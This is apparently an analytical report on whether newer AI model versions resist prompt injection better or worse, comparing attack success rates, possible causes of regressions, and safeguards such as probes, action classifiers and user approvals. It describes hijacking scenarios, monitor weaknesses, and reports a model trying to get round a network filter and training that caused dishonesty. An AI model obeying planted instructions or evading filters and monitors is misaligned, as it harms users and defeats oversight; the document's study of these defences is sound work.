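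| Browser use, thinking off (of 129) | 17.8 (60) | – | 1.01 (7) | 4.30 (15) |
| 28-scenario benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.0 |

The Opus 4.8 figures for coding, computer use and browser use are the same as in the May card. Anthropic evidently treated these as the same tests and reused its earlier results, so the newer models can also be compared with those in the May and April cards, provided the test software didn't change.

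### A possible small regression in Mythos 5

Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had tested alongside Opus 4.7. In computer use with thinking on, the attack success rate rose from 0.43 per cent (12 of 2,800 attempts) for Mythos Preview to 0.82 per cent (23 of 2,800) for Mythos 5.

A single scenario could account for all 11 extra successes behind this doubling. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's resistance as broadly comparable with that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and placed it between the two on coding and computer-use tests. This description is consistent with the figures but imprecise, because Mythos 5's attack success rate in computer use was about twice Mythos Preview's and about a ninth of Opus 4.8's. On an external benchmark from Gray Swan, Mythos 5 had the best result of any model up to then. These results are weak evidence of a small decline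 in resistance during computer use and no evidence of a general decline.

Mythos 5 was much weaker in the browser than in computer use. In the browser, 29.7 per cent of injection attempts succeeded, almost as many as against Opus 4.8. The model's computer-use result was a poor predictor of its browser result, even though both tests involve reading pages on a screen.

### Sonnet 5's gains differ by surface

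Anthropic's system card describes Sonnet 5 as the successor to Sonnet 4.6. In computer use, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 12.0 to 2.25 per cent with thinking on, and from 14.4 to 6.04 per cent with it off. The number of scenarios in which attackers hijacked the model fell much less, from six to four with thinking on and from nine to seven with it off. Attackers needed more attempts against Sonnet 5, but could still hijack it in half the scenarios with thinking off.

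The improvement was far larger in the browser. With thinking on, 50.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5. In coding, the rate fell from 12.71 to 0.31 per cent, although that comparison puts Sonnet 4.6 at a disadvantage because Gray Swan had trained the coding attacker partly against it.

Hijacking through a graphical interface succeeded in 6.04 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking off and 6.21 per cent against Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 was about 18 times harder to hijack in the browser. A single overall ranking of the two models would hide this difference.

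### Opus 5 and the recovery in computer use

Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every row of the table. In computer use with thinking on, successful attempts fell from 200 to 15, and hijacked scenarios fell from seven to one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the change in scenarios, the same as for the decline in resistance from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, when hijacked scenarios rose from one to seven. With thinking off, hijacked scenarios fell from nine to one, with a p-value of about 0.004. The evidence for the recovery is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence for the decline.

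Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model to date" on all four surfaces. The company's July tables compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 but omit Opus 4.7, which had done about as well as Opus 5 in computer use. With thinking on, 13 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 15 against Opus 5, in one scenario for each model. With thinking off, 11 attempts succeeded against each model, in three scenarios for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 5. On this evidence, Opus 5 regained the resistance that Opus 4.8 had lost in computer use but was not clearly more resistant than Opus 4.7.

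With thinking on, the same attacker hijacked four successive Opus versions in 11, one, seven and one of the 14 scenarios, respectively. Customers who installed every update between February and July would have seen their exposure fall sharply, rise, then fall again. Those who went straight from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 would have seen almost no change.

In coding, Opus 5 did resist prompt injection better than Opus 4.7. With thinking on, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 2.34 per cent against Opus 4.7, and the number of scenarios hijacked fell from 24 to 13 of 40. With thinking off, the number of scenarios hijacked fell from 37 to eight.

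The 28-scenario benchmark provides weaker support. Attack success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, and attack success on a single attempt fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. The first change is in the same direction as the other results, but on its own it could be chance, because a 3.5-point fall is equivalent to only about one scenario in 28.

### Why the smaller model did better in the browser

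Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 came out within weeks of each other, and Sonnet 5, the smaller model, resisted prompt injection better in the browser. Without safeguards and with thinking on, 0.93 per cent of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 3.70 per cent against Opus 5.

The gap is smaller than those rates suggest. Out of 1,290 attempts, 12 succeeded against Sonnet 5 and about 48 against Opus 5, but the successes came from a similar number of environments, nine for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 5. In those environments, four or five attempts out of ten succeeded against Opus 5, while usually only one did against Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would therefore be the easier target for an attacker who makes a single attempt, but the two models are about equally vulnerable to one who can try ten times.

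Sonnet 5 also did slightly better in coding, while Opus 5 was clearly better in computer use, especially with thinking off. So a customer who moved from Sonnet 5 to the newer and more capable Opus 5 would have been safer in computer use but possibly less safe on two other surfaces.

Both browser results may be too favourable, because red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5's 0.93 per cent is close to the 0.74 per cent that Opus 4.7 scored in April against attacks made for its predecessor.

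The sudden drop in attack success is one reason to think the newer models did learn something general. The attacks worked almost as well on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8, then almost stopped working on Sonnet 5, which came out later the same month. If the attacks had simply become outdated, they should have worked less well on each new model. Anthropic also says that its models never see the test environments during training, so Sonnet 5 can't have memorised them. But it could have trained on similar attacks, and red-teamers who studied Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 directly might find others that work.

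### GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic also ran the 28-scenario benchmark on other companies' models, including two generations from OpenAI. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The difference amounts to about a fifth of one scenario, so resistance didn't measurably change.

The two less capable models in the same generation were easier to hijack, with rates of 30.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A customer who replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna would have got a model that was hijacked about twice as often on this test. Whether an update to GPT-5.6 counts as a regression therefore depends on which of the three models the customer chose.

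These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, although Anthropic didn't build the benchmark alone. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models through their public service, which may have included safeguards. If OpenAI changed those safeguards between the two generations, the results for the models alone could differ from the published ones.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" but doesn't give a figure or name a surface. Opus 5 had already resisted every attempt in 13 of the 14 scenarios in the computer-use test, so it would take a harder test to show much further improvement there.

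### Is Opus 4.8 an exception?

The two clear declines, in Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.8, were found with very different tests. Cao and colleagues used fixed attacks they had written themselves, while Anthropic used an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. Finding a decline with both methods suggests that regressions are a recurring risk, though less common than improvements.

There are too few updates to calculate a reliable rate of regression, and several of the tests could have detected only a large change. Developers ran nearly all of the tests. VPI-Bench, the only one of these comparisons between successive versions that outsiders ran, found a decline. That may be a coincidence, but it makes the developers' mostly flat or improving results less reassuring.

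The table lists the updates in order. Rates are per attempt, without safeguards and with thinking on, unless otherwise noted. The table stops at Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 and leaves out newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, listed in Anthropic's *Announcements* under 9 November 2026.

| Update | Test | Did the test stay the same? | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 | VPI-Bench, pop-ups on a shopping site | Yes, with Anthropic's own protection on | 4.4 to 31.7% completed | Worse |
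| Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 | VPI-Bench, email | Yes, with Anthropic's own protection on | 44.9 to 37.2% completed | Unchanged, within noise |
| Operator, GPT-4o to o3 | 31 browser scenarios | Yes | 23 to 20% of scenarios | Unchanged, within noise |
| Opus 4 to 4.1 | No figures published | Unknown | "Very similar", according to Anthropic | Unchanged, by the developer's account |
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Browser extension | Yes | 13.8% for both | Unchanged |
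| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Computer use, stronger attacker | Yes | 11 of 14 scenarios for both | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Computer use | Yes, but the attacker had probably practised on Opus 4.6 | 17.8 to 0.46% | Better, by an uncertain amount |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Browser | Yes, but red-teamers made the attacks for Opus 4.6 | 45.8 to 0.74% | Not comparable |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Computer use | Yes | 0.46 to 7.14% | Worse |
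| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Computer use | Apparently | 0.43 to 0.82% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | Computer use | Apparently | 12.0 to 2.25% | Better |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Computer use | Yes | 7.14 to 0.54% | Better |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 28-scenario benchmark | Yes, but safeguards may have differed | 20.8 to 20.0% within 15 attempts | Unchanged |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | No figure in the announcement | Unknown | "More resistant", according to Anthropic | Better, by the developer's account |

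## Why would a newer model be easier to hijack?

Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but doesn't trace the decline to a particular change in training. In partial defence, it says the new model strikes a better balance between stopping attacks and leaving harmless content alone. The other explanations are inferences, some made by outsiders and some drawn from results the company published about other behaviour.

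Any explanation has to fit three test results: the decline was largest in computer use, it appeared there with thinking on and off, and it was gone in Opus 5 two months later. Several causes may have combined, and only Anthropic could separate them, by retraining the model with one part of its training changed.

### A trade with false positives

An agent that treats every odd sentence as an attack is hard to hijack but not very useful. Ordinary emails and web pages contain instructions, such as "please forward this to Anna before noon" or a prompt to click a button. If the agent stops at each one, it interrupts the user's work.

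Suppose a model gives every passage a suspicion score and treats anything above a threshold t as an attack. Let the scores of harmless passages follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Let the scores of malicious ones follow an identical curve centred on d, so that d measures how well the model tells the two apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

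- the share of harmless passages it wrongly treats as attacks is 1 − Φ(t);
- the share of attacks it misses is Φ(t − d).

Raising the threshold lowers the first share and raises the second. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | d | t | False positives per 1,000 harmless passages | Attacks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3.89 | 1.28 | 100 | 5 |
| Relaxed, equally good at telling them apart | 3.89 | 2.42 | 8 | 71 |
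| Suspicious, worse at telling them apart | 2.75 | 1.28 | 100 | 71 |

The numbers in the last column are close to the computer-use results with thinking on, 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 7.14 per cent for Opus 4.8. The rest of the table is invented. Moving from the first model to the second gives users fewer interruptions in return for more risk, while moving from the first to the third adds risk with no benefit in return. Both moves raise the attack success rate by the same amount, so you can't tell from that rate alone which one happened.

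Anthropic says the change was a trade-off. According to the May card, Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for prompt injections less often and disrupts legitimate tasks less. Alongside the coding results with safeguards on, the company says it believes the model represents "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives". But its pages on prompt injection give no false-positive rate for either model, so readers can't check the claim or see what users gained.

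In the example, the trade requires false positives to fall more than tenfold. That figure is only a rough guide, because real models don't apply one fixed threshold and attacks fail for reasons other than suspicion. Still, if a trade explains most of the computer-use decline, the drop in false positives should have been large and easy to measure.

In February, Anthropic published figures for both sides of such a trade-off when it replaced the detectors around its browser agents. The new detectors produced 15 times fewer false positives in real traffic. In a test of 389 browser scenarios, attackers hijacked Opus 4.6 in three scenarios with the new detectors, up from one with the old. The number also rose by two for Opus 4.5 and for Sonnet 4.5. That was a small increase in hijacks for a large drop in false positives, but the change was to software outside the model, whereas Opus 4.8 did worse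 with no safeguards at all.

Other results suggest Opus 4.8 is less suspicious in general. In Anthropic's automated audit, where one model probes another for bad behaviour across about 1,300 scenarios, Opus 4.8 refused legitimate requests less often than Opus 4.7 did. Sonnet 5 may have become more suspicious. Anthropic says it resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses acceptable security-related coding requests more often. The refusal results concern requests from users, so they are only indirect evidence about how the models treat web pages and emails.

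The trade-off between refusing few legitimate requests and resisting attacks isn't inevitable. Mythos Preview refused legitimate requests about as rarely as Opus 4.8, yet with thinking on, only 0.43 per cent of computer-use attacks on it succeeded. A better model can improve on both, like an imaginary model with a larger d.

Anthropic could test this explanation by giving Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same harmless pages, each containing an instruction that looks a little like an attack. If Opus 4.8 wrongly stopped on nearly as many pages as Opus 4.7, a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks could not be the main cause.

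### Training that Anthropic removed

Part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic mentions the change when discussing Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a retail business and deals with other agents. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour in the simulation, but its business did less well because the model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

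The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the removal also made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection. He argues that a model that no longer trains against adversarial agents will be easier to trick.

Anthropic's account supports the first half of this argument. Anthropic removed the training between the two versions, and Opus 4.8 was easier to deceive in at least one setting. But the passage doesn't mention prompt injection or say whether the training included planted instructions or graphical interfaces. The pages on prompt injection don't mention the removed training.

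Falling for a scam and obeying an injection are slightly different failures. Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop. If a supplier tricks it into paying $500 for goods worth $200, the agent is still trying to serve the shop's owner. If it obeys a hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice to send out the customer list, it has taken on someone else's goal. Practice at haggling would help only against the overcharging. A general habit of distrusting text from strangers would help against both, but outsiders don't know whether the training taught that habit.

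The timing partly fits this explanation. Resistance to prompt injection in computer use improved sharply with Opus 4.7 and fell with Opus 4.8, as we would expect if the training helped and only Opus 4.7 received it. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 had the same training. If Opus 4.6 did, something else must have caused the improvement in Opus 4.7, and losing it could also have caused the decline in Opus 4.8.

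It is harder to explain why the decline was so much larger in computer use than elsewhere. Dealing with dishonest suppliers seems closer to reading emails and records than to operating a desktop, yet the decline in tool use was small and could be noise. The tool-use test was old and easy, so it may have missed a larger change.

In May, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. If Opus 5 received that training, its recovery would be evidence for Mowshowitz's theory. The best test would be to train two copies of Opus 4.8, one with the removed training and one without it, and run the same attacker on both. If they were equally easy to hijack, his theory would be wrong.

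### Readiness to start a task

Opus 4.8 also refused users' requests for help with harmful computer tasks less often than Opus 4.7 did, 81.7 per cent of the time compared with 89.3 per cent. Out of Anthropic's 224 attempts on each model, Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 24 and Opus 4.8 failed to refuse 41. Treating the attempts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that because each of the 112 tasks appears twice.

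Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the newer model examining a task's purpose less carefully before starting. For example, it was more likely to treat a request to collect public data as purely technical.

The same habit could make an agent easier to hijack. Before acting, a careful agent might consider who wants the action and why. That check could catch both a harmful request from the user and an instruction planted by a stranger. An agent that skips it would be more exposed to both. Anthropic doesn't make this connection.

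A general loss of scrutiny can't explain the results from coding, where Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests from users but worse at ignoring injected instructions. It refused 95.08 per cent of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up from 91.15 per cent for Opus 4.7. But a single injection attempt in coding succeeded three times as often against Opus 4.8.

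Opus 4.8 isn't more impulsive overall, either. In another test, Anthropic gave models desktop tasks that it had made impossible, such as tagging a GitHub issue that didn't exist. Instead of reporting the problem, an overeager agent might create the issue itself and not mention it. Opus 4.8 was overeager less often than any previous Claude model. Some people who tried it before release complained that it stopped too early and asked unnecessary questions.

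So the model seems less likely to question a task's purpose, but no more reckless in carrying it out. The malicious-task test also gave models both graphical tools and typed commands, so the lower refusal rate may not be specific to graphical tools. Reading the model's reasoning in hijacked runs would help show whether a lack of scrutiny is the cause. It would not be the cause if Opus 4.8 questioned planted instructions as often as Opus 4.7 and obeyed them anyway.

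### Safety training that carries over poorly to screens

In a small pilot for the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic let an automated auditor test the model on a desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The auditor got Opus 4.6 to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. In another case, the model helped with the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Some of the misuse was absent or much rarer when models interacted only through text. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical user interfaces).

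The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* attributes the finding to a failure to generalise, in which models learn to reject malicious requests in conversation but don't fully apply the lesson when using tools. This is plausible, since a model trained to recognise danger mostly in chat may be slower to recognise it in a spreadsheet cell or a dialog box. However, the pilot studied harmful requests from users, so applying the result to prompt injection requires a further inference.

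Poor carry-over can't explain the decline by itself, because it existed before the decline. Opus 4.5 did similarly in the pilot, and Opus 4.7, released after both models, resisted nearly every computer-use attack. But poor carry-over could explain why the decline was largest in computer use. If resistance there depends on relatively little training, a change made for some other reason might weaken it more than it weakens resistance in coding.

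Later models give mixed support to the idea that training carries over poorly to the desktop. With thinking off, Sonnet 5 was much easier to hijack in computer use than in the browser or in coding, which is consistent with this idea. But Mythos 5 resisted hijacking well in computer use and badly in the browser.

One comparison even suggests that Opus 4.8 learned to behave better in graphical interfaces. Anthropic found that standing instructions reduced Opus 4.6's overeager behaviour in coding but not in graphical interfaces, whereas for Opus 4.8 they worked in both. This is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of training for graphical interfaces, although obeying the developer's instructions is different from resisting a stranger's.

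A fairer test would give Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same task and planted instruction twice, once as text and once on a screen. If Opus 4.8 were easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 by the same amount in both forms, the graphical interface would not be the cause.

### Do more capable models obey more planted instructions?

Developers train each new model to follow instructions more reliably, so a newer model could also follow more of the instructions that attackers plant in what it reads. Alternatively, a more capable model could follow planted instructions just as often as its predecessor but complete the attacker's task more often. Either change would raise the attack success rate.

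Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models as agents working in a terminal, so their results apply only indirectly to graphical interfaces. To measure hijacking, they had a language model read a record of each run and judge whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions. They separately used a program to look for traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The table shows the results for some of the models, as percentages.

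| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Runs judged hijacked | Runs with traces of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5 | 29.9 | 16.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5 | 41.9 | 36.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 12.6 | 19.6 |

Knowledge doesn't seem to make models easier to hijack. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between the share of runs judged hijacked and scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores tended to be hijacked slightly less often, but with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

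How well a model does the agent's job may be a more relevant measure of capability. Correlations calculated from the published table cover 17 models. They exclude Claude 3 Haiku, which has no results for ordinary tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs were cut short by a spending limit. How often a model completes ordinary tasks has a correlation of about 0.07 with how often it is judged hijacked, which is close to zero, and about 0.46 with how often it leaves traces of the attack.

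That difference supports the idea that more capable models finish more of what attackers ask but are no more likely to start. The evidence is modest, since a correlation of 0.46 across 17 models has a p-value of about 0.06. The trace measure can also count harmless activity as an attack, and an agent that does more leaves more traces.

A capable agent can follow an attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate steps in the job and carried them out. It also completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs, so many users would have seen a finished job and no obvious sign of trouble.

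But GPT-5.4 completed ordinary tasks exactly as often as GPT-5 and was judged hijacked less than half as often. The newer of the two Flash-Lite models was much better at the tasks than the older one, but also much easier to hijack. So capability doesn't determine how well a model resists hijacking, and a newer version can be better or worse at it.

The exact rates are uncertain. The language model that judged the runs missed 24 of the 60 hijackings that people found in a sample. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, only 22.4 per cent worked again. Much of what they measured therefore depended on the software around the model.

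Among Claude models, greater capability alone is a poor explanation for why a newer model would be easier to hijack. Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.8, but when it had thinking on, Anthropic's attacker failed in every coding attempt against it. Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 on every test Anthropic reported for both.

Being better at completing tasks could still account for part of the decline. Anthropic ran simulated influence campaigns using versions of its models with reduced safety training, to measure ability without refusals. Opus 4.8 completed 73.3 per cent of the steps in a voter-suppression campaign, compared with 57.1 per cent for Opus 4.7. It did better mostly because it persisted when the simulated platform suspended its accounts or detected its activity. A hijacked agent that is equally persistent might complete an attacker's task that its predecessor would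 have abandoned.

Anthropic could test whether Opus 4.7 resisted the attacks only because it was less capable by giving it the attackers' goals as ordinary requests in the seven computer-use scenarios where Opus 4.8 failed. If Opus 4.7 could complete them, incompetence didn't explain its resistance. Claude's resistance also declined earlier, from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7. Cao and colleagues found that the newer model attempted the attackers' goals more often but completed a smaller share of those it attempted, so better completion didn't cause that decline.

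### Resistance lost in later training

Resistance can also weaken even if nobody removes the training behind it, because later training for other purposes changes the same weights. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. For example, training Opus 4.8 to program better or be more honest could have weakened its resistance to planted instructions.

The removed business training had a similar documented side effect, because lessons meant to protect the model also made it less honest. Anthropic reported that snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training had different strengths. Scores on two tests of dangerous knowledge also showed modest, unexplained declines as training went on. Both observations show that abilities can shift during training without anyone intending it, though neither concerns prompt injection.

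This explanation fits almost any decline, so it is hard to refute from outside Anthropic. To test it, Anthropic could run the same attacker on successive training snapshots of Opus 4.8. If early snapshots resisted well and later ones did not, later training would be the likely cause, and the snapshot where resistance fell would show which stage to examine. If resistance was poor from the start, the model did not forget it, and the cause must be something the model was never taught.

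### When thinking helps the attacker

Reasoning before acting gives a model more chances to recognize that an instruction came from a web page and is unrelated to the user's request, but also more chances to justify following it. The published results suggest that both happen.

The table shows the attack success rate per attempt with thinking on, divided by the rate with thinking off. A value below 1 means thinking protected the model. Tests differ between some rows, but each ratio compares one model with itself on the same test.

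| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 1.26 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Opus 4.6 | no successes | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.77 |

Thinking made every model that was ever hijacked in coding harder to hijack there, but it made four of the six models easier to hijack in the browser. Opus 4.8 had the largest increase, and the effect extended beyond a few unusual pages. Attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 browser environments with thinking on and in 60 with it off.

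Anthropic had been surprised before to see thinking make a model easier to hijack. On the ART benchmark of old tool-use attacks, the success rate against Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts was 21.7 per cent with thinking and 14.8 per cent without. Anthropic said thinking had made previous Claude models more resistant. It was still investigating, but what it could learn was limited because it lacked access to the benchmark's scenarios and the model's answers. Yet the pattern wasn't new, since the same system card shows that thinking more than doubled the success rate per attempt against Sonnet 4.5 in computer use.

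Anthropic doesn't explain why thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser. One possible reason is that the model uses its thinking to justify actions it has doubts about. Anthropic found rare cases of this while monitoring the model's use inside the company, with no attacker involved. When a network filter blocked some websites during evaluations, Opus 4.8 wrote that "this is getting into evasion territory", decided that the task was legitimate, and tried to get round the filter. A well-written injection could supply the justification for a similar decision.

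Reasoning may help the model more in coding because planted instructions are easier to recognize there. A comment that tells an agent to upload a password file clearly doesn't belong in a request to fix a bug. On a website, following the page's instructions is often part of the task, so a model that reasons more may find more reasons to comply. Reading the model's reasoning from successful attacks would test this explanation. If the reasoning rarely mentioned the planted instruction, or never tried to justify following it, that would count against the explanation.

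However, thinking can't explain why the newer model is easier to hijack during computer use. The attack success rate per attempt rose about as steeply with thinking off, when the model acts without writing out any reasoning, as with it on.

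## Do safeguards outside the model close the gap?

In the summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic writes that its safeguards close "the gap between the models in practice". The card's results support this claim for browser use, only partly for coding, and not for computer use.

A safeguard can act when the agent reads a planted instruction or just before the agent carries it out. Some safeguards are automatic, and others leave the decision to a person.

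### Inspecting what the agent reads

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input. These are the long lists of numbers that the model's network computes from a page's text or image before it produces a reply. Developers train the probe on examples with and without injections until it can tell them apart. Running it takes little extra compute because the model has already done most of the calculation. Ye and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to study role confusion.

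Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the agent acts on it. Anthropic says that when a probe finds something suspicious in its coding agent, the software adds a warning to the agent's input to distrust the content and stick to what the user asked for. If the shopper's agent had this safeguard, it would still receive the line about the garden gnome, but with a warning attached. The model still makes the final decision, so a model that is easier to hijack may also be more likely to ignore the warning.

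An update can weaken the probe as well. If the probe reads the representations of the agent's own model, new weights change its input, and the developer has to retrain the probe. Anthropic doesn't say in its pages on prompt injection whether it retrained the probes for Opus 4.8.

Developers can also scan the content itself. The classifiers in Anthropic's Chrome extension look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When Anthropic tested the extension with Opus 4.5 in 2025, the first version of the classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. Better classifiers, and a better response when they flagged something, lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

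OpenAI's Operator had a monitor that watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible injection. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Even that low false positive rate could be a problem because injections are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users might learn to dismiss its warnings.

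Developers can improve a monitor much faster than they can retrain a model. After one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks its monitor caught from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. But such a quick improvement suggests that OpenAI tuned the monitor on attacks much like those in the test, so it may catch a smaller share of new ones.

### Checking what the agent is about to do

A second model can compare each action with the user's request before the action runs. If the shopper asked only for a hose, adding a gnome to the basket should look wrong even if every scan of the page missed the hidden line. Anthropic's version, auto mode, combines probes with a classifier that judges actions. When Anthropic introduced it for coding, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model was doing the work, so updating the agent's model doesn't have to change the classifier.

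Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input, because a hijacked agent might otherwise argue that its action was safe. In early tests, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of 10,000 samples of ordinary traffic. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier's faster first stage, used alone, missed fewer cases of both kinds but wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary traffic.

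Google's Gemini assistant has a similar check. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a separate agent that compares the original request, the steps taken so far and the exact action proposed. It asks the user to confirm actions with serious consequences, even if the user has told Gemini to always allow that tool.

Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. These rules don't depend on detecting an injection, so rewording the attack won't get round them. That makes them closer than any detector to a database's parameterised queries, but they only protect against the actions they cover. Google doesn't publish attack success rates for any of these layers.

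### Asking the user

Operator was supposed to ask the user for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or doing anything else with effects outside the browser. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90 per cent.

Those tests covered mistakes rather than attacks. The model decided when to ask, so an injection that hijacked it could also have stopped it from asking. An update that weakened the model's resistance to injection could therefore weaken this protection too.

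Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works while its user is away, keeps approvals outside the model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the user sees a card showing the proposed action, its destination and its content, and nothing the agent reads can answer it. Some actions, such as moving money between bank accounts, are off limits even with approval. Duet also can't read the user's passwords or sign-in tokens, which limits what an attacker could steal through a hijacked agent.

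A developer can require the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent on email services whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A user who was watching might miss an instruction in white text but could still see the agent start to forward the wrong email. Gemini instead hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages.

All of this relies on people paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled study reported in Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted among an agent's requests, while auto mode's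 classifier caught 89 per cent.

Anthropic cited that study when it announced that auto mode would replace step-by-step approval as the default in Claude Code. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous actions. The study tested commands in a coding agent, and people might be better at spotting a strange purchase than a strange command.

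### How Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 compare with safeguards on

The table shows attack success rates with safeguards on, as percentages of attempts or of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test, with safeguards | Opus 4.7, thinking on | Opus 4.8, thinking on | Opus 4.7, thinking off | Opus 4.8, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, per attempt | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Browser use, within 10 attempts | 12.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
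| Coding, per attempt | 0.43 | 2.09 | 1.76 | 4.11 |
| Coding, within 200 attempts | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.61 | 5.11 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| Computer use, within 200 attempts | 14.29 | 57.1 | 35.71 | 64.3 |

Whether the safeguards close the gap depends partly on which version of Opus 4.7 Anthropic means. If it means the one without safeguards, its claim holds for coding. With thinking on, 2.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, compared with 2.34 per cent against Opus 4.7 without them.

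But Opus 4.7 had safeguards too, so people who update within Anthropic's products move from one protected model to another. With thinking on, coding attacks succeeded almost five times as often against the protected Opus 4.8 as against the protected Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges this on its coding page, calling it "a slight regression".

The safeguards also helped Opus 4.8 less than Opus 4.7 in coding. With thinking on, they cut successful attempts by 70 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 82 per cent for Opus 4.7. The gap between the models' attack success rates shrank from 4.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's rate went from three times Opus 4.7's to almost five times. An attacker with 200 attempts did about equally well against both models without safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker hijacked Opus 4.7 in 10 of the 40 scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 15, though a difference of five scenarios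 could be chance.

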